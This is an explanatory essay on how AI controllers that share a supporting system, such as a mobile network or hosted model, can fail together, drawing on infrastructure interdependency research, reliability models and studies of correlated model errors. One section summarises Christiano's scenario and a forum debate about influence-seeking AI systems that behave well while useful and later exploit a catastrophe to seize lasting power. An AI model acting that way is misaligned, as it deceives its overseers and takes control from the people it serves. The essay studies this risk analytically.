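# Correlated failure of AI controllers that depend on a shared supporting system

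## The question and where it comes from

Correlated failure of AI controllers occurs when many automated systems fail at about the same time because something they all rely on has stopped working. The subject joins two lines of research. Engineers have long studied how failures spread between electricity, telephone and water networks. AI safety researchers ask what happens when systems that learned their behaviour from data run much of a society's daily operations, and conditions arise that the data did not cover.

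Three AI controllers operate in a hypothetical city. One times the traffic signals using camera counts, another sets the chlorine dose at the waterworks using sensors along the pipes, and a third steers a fleet of delivery vehicles. Three firms built them for three customers, and no one at city hall thinks of them as one system. But all three send their data over the same mobile network, and at 5.31 p.m. on a weekday the network goes down. The signals revert to a fixed timetable written for lighter traffic. The waterworks keeps dosing based on its last reading. The delivery vehicles stop where they are, a few of them in junctions that the signals were already failing to clear. None of the programs has a bug, and the city could probably have coped if only one had lost its connection.

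The city is invented, though driverless taxis run by Waymo and Baidu have stopped in large numbers on real streets. The example is enough to define some terms. A controller, such as a thermostat, is a system that reads measurements and acts on a process without waiting for a person. An AI controller chooses its actions with a learned model, which is a rule that a computer worked out from past data. A supporting system is something a controller needs but does not control, such as electricity, a mobile network, satellite timing, a cloud service or a model that runs on another company's computers. A dependency is a one-way link in which the state of one system affects whether another can work. The waterworks in the example depends on the mobile network, but the network can work without the waterworks.

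Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. The definition is statistical, so it covers any cause, such as a shared network, a heatwave or a common programming error. A learned system is off-distribution when conditions fall outside the range in which its developers trained and tested it. Unlike a controller that has lost power, an off-distribution controller usually keeps acting, and nobody has checked what it does in those conditions.

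### Christiano's scenario

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019), a post on LessWrong, a forum much used by AI safety researchers, is the best-known account of one shock pushing many learned systems outside the conditions they were trained on at the same time. Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), expected an AI catastrophe to be more gradual than the stock picture, in which a single malicious machine surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. He described it in two parts. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, and slowly lose the ability to steer. The second can end in a sudden breakdown.

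In Christiano's scenario, the breakdown begins when society is already weakened, for example by a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Such a period creates local shocks and is also the first moment at which recovery might be impossible. A few automated systems go wrong in response to a shock. Their errors enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained in, and those systems fail as well. He called this "a rapidly cascading series of automation failures". People would probably make it worse, because fear and the collapse of ordinary incentives would put them in unfamiliar conditions too.

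Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on brittle machines, which he thought might be very expensive. He added that people might not make this effort in time, because the medium-sized failures that would warn them may never happen if engineers are good at catching small ones.

Christiano's story also includes systems that seek influence for themselves, which the invented city does not have. He feared that training would produce some of these systems, since performing well in training is a good way to obtain influence. They would make themselves useful for as long as that benefited them. Once a failure beyond recovery became possible, they would have more to gain from their position in the aftermath than from continued good behaviour. For Christiano, the main difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident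 is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

A plainer version leaves that ingredient out. Its controllers fail because a supporting system has gone and nobody prepared them for its absence, not because they are scheming against anyone. The shock, the move off-distribution and the compounding of failures all carry over from Christiano's version, but his reason for expecting permanent damage does not. Permanent damage would need another cause, such as systems that need one another to restart.

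The comments under the post show why the versions should be kept separate. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the most influential systems in Christiano's account would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen the safeguards against one. He noted that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and commit to a plan. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, replied that past a certain point a system might gain influence faster, or more surely, by causing a catastrophe than by working within the rules, perhaps because it expected people to organise and take its influence back, or expected to seize resources in the confusion. On coordination, Dai pointed to China's warlord era, when many military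 commanders became warlords without much of a common plan.

Ngo then narrowed the disagreement to whether a group of systems that stood to benefit from a catastrophe could bring it about while others opposed them. Ngo thought this would be hard if each system had about as much power as a present-day company, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai expected systems to cross that threshold sooner or later if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo agreed, but with a good deal of uncertainty.

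Ngo's objection concerns what the systems would choose. A signal controller that has lost its network isn't making that kind of choice, so the objection doesn't apply to the plainer version, though it has real force against Christiano's. The controllers' owners do have something to lose, but each mainly sees the loss from their own system's failure, and the harm in the invented city came from three systems failing at once.

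A different objection applies to both versions. One commenter, who had returned to the post for concrete examples, found it too vague to rule anything out. It doesn't explain what the failing systems are doing or how to distinguish shocks that society can recover from and those it can't. It also leaves unclear whether AI would have to control armies for the failure to be irrecoverable, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. The commenter ended up less convinced of the scenario than before. That seems a fair response to the 2019 text, though some of the missing detail now exists, at least for infrastructure.

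### How much AI already controls

In December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which argues that AI is becoming essential to managing America's energy grid, keeping its transport safe and protecting its communications networks. *Load-Bearing* also argues that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks, and compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they are still struggling with. A model failure at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, but the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off customers' power or water.

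Pendleton and colleagues make two points that bear directly on correlated failure. The first is that AI helps to run power, water and telecommunications, while the data centres behind AI need all three. They also expect that, as AI gradually replaces human labour, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene during a failure or to reverse course afterwards.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the same loop from the electricity companies' side. As utilities bring cloud computing into their operations, they rely more on data centres, which use large amounts of electricity. Demand from data centres follows the computing load, whereas older demand followed the weather and the time of day. The paper adds that planning such a grid already exceeds what people can work out unaided, and that leaving it to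 AI may condition them not to understand the system the AI itself depends on.

"Essential to managing the grid" can describe many kinds of AI, however, from a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand to one that opens a valve. When a system that advises goes down, an operator has less help, but when a system that acts goes down, someone or something else has to take over the process within the time the process allows. Only systems that act are controllers in the sense defined above.

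Waterworks provide the clearest cases of AI that acts. K-water, South Korea's state water company, has built it into 43 treatment plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that the software controls all eight stages of treatment, from the intake to the final filters. It runs its analysis every one to five minutes, using models built from one to three years of operating data, and sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. To dose coagulant, which makes dirt clump together and settle, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types and then predicts the right amount. Operators used to run a laboratory test, look up a reference table and adjust the dose by hand, and responding to a sudden change in the water took more than half an hour. K-water puts the savings at more than $6.6 million a year.

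In the same design, a lost data link might fall outside the training conditions, because the models Shin names cover only states of the water: normal water, high turbidity, heavy rain and excessive algae. K-water may have prepared separately for a lost link with a fallback, meaning what a controller does, or who takes over, when it cannot work normally. If the fallback is the old laboratory routine, it takes at least six times as long as the software and needs people. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government, summarising a presentation on K-water's plant at Hwaseong, recorded a staff of 25 working in teams of four at a site that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, with minimal human involvement in the doses the AI calculates.

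Even there, some of the AI only advises. According to K-water's own description, *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the operating software switches pumps on and off, while the energy system suggests plans and the maintenance system suggests likely causes of a fault. Losing the two advisory systems for an evening would hardly matter.

Other Korean operators have done the same. The city of Daejeon put an automatic coagulant system at its Wolpyeong plant into full operation in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Busan has started a project for an autonomously operated plant, which Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) describes as the first in the country for a local waterworks. Moving from advising to acting can be a small step. SK ecoplant, which runs treatment works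 and incinerators, announced in August 2024 that AI that had only suggested settings to its operators would choose and apply them without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*.

Electricity grid operators seem more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of forecasts and recommendations for control-room staff. China Daily (2025) reported that in the Chinese city of Jiaxing, a "virtual chief dispatcher" named Qihang helped a human dispatcher deal with a fault hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. In Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*, Gao Hongchao, who works on a national Chinese project to coordinate many small power sources, explains the caution by saying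 that a grid that puts reliability first cannot make full use of AI for dispatch, and that the law does not yet settle who is responsible for its errors.

There are exceptions nearer the edges of the grid. Dialogue Earth also cites more than 150 uses of AI to reduce peak demand in Shenzhen between 2023 and 2025. Xinhua (2026) describes software that takes a factory manager's plain-language instruction and within seconds produces a charging schedule for the site's batteries. In the United States, according to Stewart and colleagues, grid operators already use AI to isolate faults as well as to monitor lines and forecast supply and demand. Utilities probably differ in how often they let AI isolate a fault without a person's approval.

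Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers AI in the equipment that runs physical processes. It places AI on a standard scale from sensors at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Large language models typically sit at the office end, and the agencies write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Smaller predictive models sit lower down. Most of these give warnings or recommendations, but some local controllers at level 1 already run small pre-trained models to balance loads or hold a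 process in a known safe state.

Their list of risks includes a greater chance of cascading failure as AI couples actions more tightly. It also includes the risk that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during an outage. This makes systems that only advise less reassuring, because an operator who has forgotten how to manage without the advice is a poor fallback, and the advice may disappear when it is most useful. Jiaxing's dispatcher turned to Qihang on the morning of a typhoon, when a network is also most likely to be down.

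It is harder to establish how much of this AI relies on distant computers. Security rules for the North American high-voltage grid currently allow no cloud service, according to *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly known as NREL. NLR therefore plans for a language model that runs on site, even on a laptop. That removes one shared support from the most important control rooms but does less for smaller utilities, which face lighter regulation. Stewart and colleagues report that many of these utilities have moved to the cloud quickly and tend to buy finished products and outside services because they cannot build their own. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and CISA tells buyers to ask about this.

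Nobody appears to have a full list of which AI controllers rely on which supporting systems. The United States does not formally designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that the sector therefore lacks, among other things, the asset mapping that this status would bring. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions in data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. That is plausible, but the examples above show that the outcome depends heavily on the particular controller and what it needs.

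The invented evening raises five questions, which need to be answered in order. What do the controllers share, and would anyone know they shared it before it failed? Why does each controller fail when it loses the shared support, given that a good fallback would prevent this? Why do they all fail at the same moment and in the same direction, when a mixture of different errors might partly cancel out? Does the failure then spread to systems that never used the lost support? And how long does it last, given that signals can be restored after an hour but Christiano's scenario requires a failure that people cannot reverse?

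## Kinds of dependency and kinds of failure

The three controllers in the invented city share a mobile network, but systems can also share a power line, a trench under a street or a rule about whose repairs come first. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, proposed a scheme for sorting such links between power grids, waterworks, telephone networks and other infrastructure. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call it the most widely used scheme in homeland security. Of its six dimensions, the kind of link, the kind of failure and the coupling (how quickly and predictably problems spread across a link) matter most for AI controllers.

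A link between two systems can be physical, cyber, geographic or logical. A physical link exists when one system uses what another produces, as a pump uses electricity. A cyber link carries information, such as a tank level sent to a distant control room. A geographic link exists when two systems are close enough that one local event can damage both, even if neither uses anything from the other. A logical link is any other way the state of one system depends on the state of another, usually through human decisions such as setting prices.

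Geographic links are easy to overlook until something damages the shared location. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Modeling* (Pederson, Dudenhoeffer et al., 2006) describes a freight train that derailed and caught fire in a Baltimore tunnel in July 2001. The fire broke a water main above the tunnel, and the flood cut electricity to about 1,200 homes. The accident also destroyed fibre-optic cables in the tunnel, which disrupted telephone and data services for several large companies, including one in New York.

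Systems form an interdependency when they depend on each other, in a pair or a ring. The National Academy of Engineering's *Interdependencies in Civil Infrastructure Systems* (2002) reports that during California's power crisis, disruption to the fuel industry sometimes cut off fuel to the plants that should have been generating the industry's electricity. High wholesale prices also spread the effects across the region through a logical link.

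### The loss of Galaxy 4

Rinaldi and colleagues' other opening example is Galaxy 4, a telecommunications satellite above Kansas that served most of the United States. On 19 May 1998 it began to spin out of control. Paging companies relied on it to reach the whole country at once. A message went through the telephone network to a terminal, up to the satellite, and down to local transmitters that broadcast it across each city. About 90% of the country's 49.5 million pager customers lost service, according to *When the Messages Stop* in the Los Angeles Times.

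The satellite also carried National Public Radio, credit card and cheque verification for petrol stations and supermarkets, and the private networks of firms such as Ford and Microsoft. A spokesman for a satellite trade group said that most people probably had not known their pagers used satellites.

When Galaxy 4 failed, paging networks that used only ground transmitters kept working, and the television network Telemundo had a backup plan and switched satellites without interrupting its broadcasts. But many paging companies had no spare satellite capacity, because it was expensive and such failures were rare. The president of PanAmSat, which ran the satellite, said that nothing like it had happened in 35 years.

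Recovery was slow because technicians had to re-aim tens of thousands of ground stations at another satellite. The largest paging company had restored service to more than 40% of its customers by the next afternoon and hoped to reach 90% two days later. In some rural areas the work could take nearly a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Problem Cuts Service to 90% of Pagers*. A cardiologist in Los Angeles spent the night at the hospital instead of relying on a pager, which would be hard for many doctors to do or for one doctor to keep doing.

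### Common cause, cascade and escalation

The scheme's three kinds of failure are cascading, escalating and common-cause. *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, by Gillette, Fisher and others, including Peerenboom, defines a cascading failure as a disruption in one infrastructure that causes a disruption in a second. An escalating failure makes a separate, independent failure worse, as when a broken water pipe takes longer to fix because a transport failure delays the repair crew. In a common-cause failure, something such as a natural disaster disrupts two or more infrastructures at the same time.

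By these definitions, the Galaxy 4 failure was both a cascade and a common-cause failure. The satellite's failure caused the paging failure, and it also cut off pagers, radio stations and card terminals at the same time. Engineers also disagree about what "cascade" means. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu (2018), in *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems*, write that in power engineering it means a sequence of component failures that successively weakens the system, which differs from the infrastructure researchers' definition.

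For controllers that share a supporting system, it is more useful to ask whether one controller's failure causes another's. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because of one shared cause, and none of them brings down another. In a cascade, each failed part disturbs or overloads the next. The Galaxy 4 satellite outage was a common-cause failure, since the pager failures did not cause the card terminal failures.

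Common-cause failures and cascades need different remedies. A second satellite would have protected the paging companies, but a power line overloaded by the failure of a neighbouring line needs spare capacity, or something that stops the neighbour's failure from reaching it. When a hosted model goes down, the controllers that use it suffer a common-cause failure. Whether a cascade follows depends mostly on what they were controlling. A stopped delivery vehicle can block a junction and delay everyone behind it, while a stopped chlorine pump is unlikely to disturb the traffic signals.

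### Coupling

A tight link leaves almost no time to respond when the support fails. Gillette and colleagues give the example of an electric pump, which stops as soon as the power does. A link is loose if a stock or an alternative can absorb the loss. For example, a treatment works with plenty of chlorine on site can keep running through a short interruption to deliveries. Tightness also depends on the user. The paging companies were tightly linked to Galaxy 4, while Telemundo's link to it was fairly loose.

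Petit and Phillips (2014) list two further contrasts under coupling: adaptive or inflexible, and linear or complex. An adaptive user can change how it works when a system it depends on fails. In a linear system, failures follow a sequence that operators expect or can at least see. In a complex one, they spread along paths that nobody planned and that may not make sense at the time, as when Baltimore's fire disrupted people's email.

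The three remaining dimensions describe the setting. The state of operation covers whether a system is running normally, under stress or under repair. An outage on a quiet night may do much less harm than one at peak demand. Infrastructure characteristics include the systems' organisation and layout. The environment covers markets, law, politics and technology. Under this heading, Gillette and colleagues argue that deregulation and mergers had removed spare capacity that once absorbed shocks. AI could also reduce spare capacity, since operators buy it partly to run closer to the minimum staff, stock and energy they need.

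### Rival schemes and the trouble with logical links

Rinaldi and colleagues defined logical links as those that fit none of their other categories, and later researchers have mostly criticised that part of the scheme. Ouyang (2014), in *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems*, tested five schemes on ten examples from real disasters, and only Rinaldi and colleagues' scheme had a category for all ten. Six were classed as "logical", including repair crews giving priority to electricity and telephones, food and fuel prices changing after a power cut, and drivers jamming the roads in search of a working petrol station. The result is weaker support for the scheme than it seems, because hardly any example could fall outside a scheme with a catch-all category.

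Pederson and colleagues used a scheme that divides much of this leftover category into separate kinds of link. Petit and Lewis compare the definitions in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*. A policy or procedural link exists where a rule connects an event in one system to an effect on another. A societal link works through public opinion, confidence, fear and culture, so habits get their own category. Another scheme in Ouyang's comparison, by Zhang and Peeta, is strongest on prices. It has one kind of link for systems that draw on the same public budget and another for systems that compete in the same market.

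The split is useful for AI because rules, prices and habits work at different speeds. If one plant added too much of a treatment chemical to its water and a regulator then ordered every waterworks to switch off the model it used, all of them would lose the model on the same day, even though only one had gone wrong. A rise in the model's price would probably drive users away gradually, over months.

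Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, object to defining logical interdependency as whatever the other three kinds leave out. They argue that this definition groups market behaviour, which nobody designs, with rules, which people write deliberately. It also suggests that a logical link can't overlap with the other kinds, although a gas pipe and a water pipe under one road share both a location and a set of rules about digging. Under their revised definition, systems are logically interdependent if the state of each depends on the other through human decisions and the formal or informal rules that guide them, and such links can exist alongside the other three kinds.

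They also show how to look for such links in written rules. They counted how often the operating rules for a system that stores stormwater and chemical spills tied each pair of facilities together. The two storage facilities had seven ties, and no other pair had more than two. Not all ties are bad, since a rule can require one operator to back up another.

### A water plant with four supports

The waterworks in the invented city can serve as a test of the whole scheme. Suppose its AI controller runs on grid power, receives pipe readings over the mobile network, timestamps them using navigation satellites, and sends them to a model hosted on another company's computers, which returns a chlorine dose. The plant has a diesel generator. The durations below are assumptions about an ordinary plant, except the hosted model's, which comes from K-water's cycle of one to five minutes.

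| Support | Kind of link | How long the plant can run without it | Who else in the city shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Physical | No time without the generator, a day with it | Almost everyone, including mobile masts and traffic signals |
| Mobile link | Cyber | About an hour on the last reading, less if the water changes | Traffic signals, delivery vehicles, repair crews |
| Satellite time | Cyber | Several days on the plant's own clock | Mobile masts, vehicle navigation, some grid equipment |
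| Hosted model | Cyber, and logical through the contract | One to five minutes, then on the last dose | Any firm that rents the same model, probably unknown to the city |

The supports in the table are less separate than they look. If the grid fails at noon, the generator starts and the pumps keep running. The mobile masts switch to batteries, which might last until four o'clock. When the batteries run out, the plant loses its readings and its model, because both came over the mobile network. The plant has then lost three of its four supports to one power cut, even though it had prepared for a power cut. Lewis and Petit call the plant's reliance on power to the masts a second-order dependency, meaning reliance on something that one's own supplier needs.

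Losing satellite time could cause trouble in the same indirect way. A cheap clock that drifts by a second or two a day is good enough for readings taken every few minutes. But many mobile masts have to agree on the time to within a few millionths of a second, so they may need the satellite signal back long before the plant does. The plant's engineers could correctly write in their plan that it can run for several days without satellite time, and still lose the mobile link on the first evening.

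Another problem with the column of durations is that the controller has two of them. It keeps dosing on a frozen reading, so its doses become wrong before it stops. A cyber link can also fail while it is still delivering data. Evans, Petit and Joyce (2015) distinguish data altered in transit from data that never came from the proper sender. A learned model that receives a false but ordinary-looking reading may dose as if it were true, and so might a simple automatic doser. An operator who adjusts doses by hand at least has a chance to notice that the water looks wrong.

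All three kinds of failure can occur in the same evening. The lost network is the common cause, and the queue behind the stranded vehicles is the beginning of a cascade. If an old pipe happens to burst, the burst escalates because its repair crew is stuck in the queue and can't be reached by phone. Residents who hear about it may fill their baths. This societal link raises demand for water at an hour when the model has few examples of rising demand in its data.

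### Links between systems that share nothing today

Suppose now that the plant installs its own copy of the model to replace the hosted one, and a neighbouring town's plant installs a copy from the same supplier. Neither plant sends anything to the other, needs the supplier to stay in business, or can be harmed by a lost connection to the model. But if the model has a flaw that shows up in, say, very cold and muddy water, both plants may overdose the water on the same morning.

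The scheme classes that failure as common-cause but has no obvious name for the link. The same problem arises with shared base models, which are general models that several firms adapt for their own products. It also arises with shared training data, because separate firms' models may learn the same mistake from the same records. How similar such models are in practice has to be measured.

The link between the two plants doesn't meet Rinaldi and colleagues' definition or Yu and colleagues' revision, because both require the state of one system to depend on the state of the other. If one plant burned down, the other would run exactly as before. One could still call the link logical, because people decided to buy from the same supplier, particularly if a purchasing rule pushed both towns towards the same product. Calling it cyber works less well. Information once flowed from a single source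 into both plants, but cutting the connection today would remove none of the risk.

The better answer is probably a fifth kind of link, based on resemblance. Reliability engineers have used this idea for years. The risk models of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) group together components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For example, NASA lists Galaxy 7, from the same fleet as Galaxy 4, among satellites that lost their control processors, probably because tiny whiskers of tin grew on relays and short-circuited them. Galaxy 7 had a main processor and a spare, and the same flaw is the suspected cause of both failures.

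A shared update channel is a cyber link, since the supplier uses it to send new software to every plant. By the usual test it is a very loose link, because a plant can run for months without an update. But a working channel can deliver a faulty update to every plant in one night, including those that have a generator, a spare radio and a good clock.

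## How a shared dependency changes the odds of failing together

Suppose the city has ten AI controllers, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. How often all ten are down at once depends on how their failures are related. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. Over the age of the universe, this would add up to about four thousandths of a second. If the controllers share a supporting system, that chance can be vastly higher, even though no single controller is down for longer.

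### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s, because a spare pump is little use if whatever stops the main pump also stops the spare. The model attributes a fraction β (beta) of each unit's downtime to causes that take down every unit at once, and the rest to the unit's own faults, which are independent of other units' faults. If each unit is down for a share q of the time, shared causes account for βq and its own faults for (1 − β)q.

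There are then two ways for all n units to be down together. A shared cause can strike, or every unit can happen to have its own fault at the same moment. Leaving out a tiny overlap between the two,

P(all n down) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

For the ten controllers, q is 0.01. If a tenth of their downtime is shared, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, which is too small to matter. All ten are therefore down together about one-thousandth of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

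| | Independent failures | A tenth of downtime shared |
|---|---|---|
| One controller down | 88 hours a year | 88 hours a year |
| At least one of the ten down | 838 hours a year | 765 hours a year |
| Two particular controllers down together | 53 minutes a year | 9.5 hours a year |
| All ten down together | Practically never | 8.8 hours a year |

An operator who tracks only one controller would see no difference between the columns. Someone who counted the hours when anything in the city was down would even prefer the second column, because some of the failures overlap.

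β also has a simple interpretation. If an engineer finds one controller down, β is roughly the chance that all the others are down too. A value of 10% may not sound alarming, but it puts a floor under the risk that extra units can't lower. With two units, the chance that all are down is 0.00108, and with ten it is still 0.00100. Cutting β to 1% would lower the floor only to one in ten thousand.

β is hard to estimate for AI controllers. Engineers estimate it from records of past failures, and for pumps and valves they have decades of records from many plants. AI controllers have no comparable history, and a short record can be misleading. If a shared outage happens once every ten years on average, there is a 61% chance that five years of records contain none, which would give an estimate of zero for β. Before Galaxy 4 failed, its operator had 35 years of experience without a similar failure.

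### Causes that reach only some controllers

Few real causes take down every unit, unlike the shared causes in the beta-factor model. A mobile network outage cuts the waterworks off from its pipe sensors but doesn't affect a controller with its own cables. The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more flexible model in 1967. In their model, every possible group of units has its own random shock, which takes down every unit in that group and no others. The shocks arrive independently, each at its own average rate, and a unit fails at the first shock to any group it belongs to.

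For two units, let λ₁ and λ₂ be the rates of the shocks that hit each one alone, and λ₁₂ the rate of the shock that hits both. The probability that the first unit survives past time s and the second past time t is

exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

The last term uses the later of the two times because both units survive only if the joint shock has not arrived by then. The beta-factor model is the special case in which shocks hit either one unit or all of them.

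Ten units can form 1,023 groups, but an engineer only needs to assign a failure rate to the groups that a real cause would take down. Suppose six of the city's controllers use the mobile network and six use the same hosted model, with two using both. If each of these systems is down 0.1% of the time, at least six controllers are down for about 17 hours a year. All ten are down only when both systems are, which happens for about half a minute a year if the systems fail independently. Marshall and Olkin's units fail permanently, but the same method works for downtime if repairs are added.

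The two supports may not fail independently. If a tenth of each support's downtime comes from power cuts that hit both, all ten controllers are down at once for 53 minutes a year instead of half a minute. The shared power cuts cause almost all of that downtime, yet the power supply wouldn't appear on any operator's list of direct suppliers for its AI.

Both models cover common-cause failures but not cascades. They also assume the rates are constant. A heatwave that raises the rate of every kind of outage at once would make failures more correlated than either model predicts.

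### Whether different designs restore independence

Two waterworks that bought copies of the same model could fail in the same way even if nothing connects them. The obvious remedy is to buy different models. Software engineers have tried something similar, called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post, dates the idea to 1978.

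In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that hope statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran the accepted versions on a million more tests, and a version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

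Six of the program versions never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight versions failed together. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would put the odds of even one such test among a million below one in a trillion.

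Writing the versions at different universities didn't help much. One version from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two were expected. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. In one, programmers checking whether three points lay on a straight line forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Two versions with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But versions with the same fault don't always fail on the same tests. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which should have been equivalent but wasn't, because the computers rounded the numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but it made more than one version fail on only eight tests.

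Diversity still offered a large gain in reliability, though the result is sometimes read as showing that it is useless. An average version failed about 700 tests in a million, while two or more versions in a randomly chosen group of three would fail on about 37. Voting would have cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 19. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600.

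Students wrote the programs, and none was longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the finding might not extend to other programs, but they also noted that many of the students had worked as professionals and that the most experienced real-time programmer among them made several of the common mistakes. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment more broadly, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

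The usual explanation comes from Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who published a probability model of such failures in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. The average failure rate p is the average of θ over all inputs. If two teams work entirely separately, the chance that both fail on input x is θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

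P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each program then fails once in a thousand inputs. Both fail once in ten thousand, not once in a million.

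If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, a random pair of versions would have failed together on about 0.5 tests per million (p²), but the observed rate was about 13 per million.

The formula applies to teams that draw on the same range of methods. Two teams that deliberately use different methods may build controllers that are less likely to fail together, because what is hard for one method may be easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be small or even negative. An automatic chlorine doser that uses a learned model could have a backup based on the chemistry of chlorine decay. A broken sensor would still impair the doser and its backup if it fed them the same false reading.

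At the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need, joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that two designs fail independently at those rates.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started to experiment with them. But if the same model or several similar models write all the versions, the inputs that are hard for one version may well be hard for the others.

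Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It resembles a region where every farmer plants the same variety of a crop, so a single disease can ruin every harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm doesn't suddenly fail. In their model, employers can rank job applicants with a common algorithm or make their own separate rankings. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own ranking, so that each employer does better by adopting it, the employers may hire worse people overall once they all use it. With separate rankings, a strong applicant whom one employer underrates is still judged independently by the next.

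A later theoretical paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), sets a limit on how much a hiring market can lose in this way, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in markets of the kind it models. We can infer little about waterworks from this, because a hiring market with bad rankings still fills its jobs, whereas controllers that fail together may leave the work undone.

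Researchers can measure whether different AI models make the same mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, examined the hypothesis that models built from the same components produce correlated results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested it on a much larger scale. They used existing answers from 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer.

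On the first leaderboard, pairs agreed on 42% of those questions, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed on 60%, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

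The random baseline probably makes the similarity look somewhat worse than it is, because exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, and two people who don't know the answer might also pick the same one. Kim and colleagues also measured only how alike two models' mistakes are when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models that rarely fail together could still give the same wrong answer every time they do. Knight and Leveson did measure how often programs fail together.

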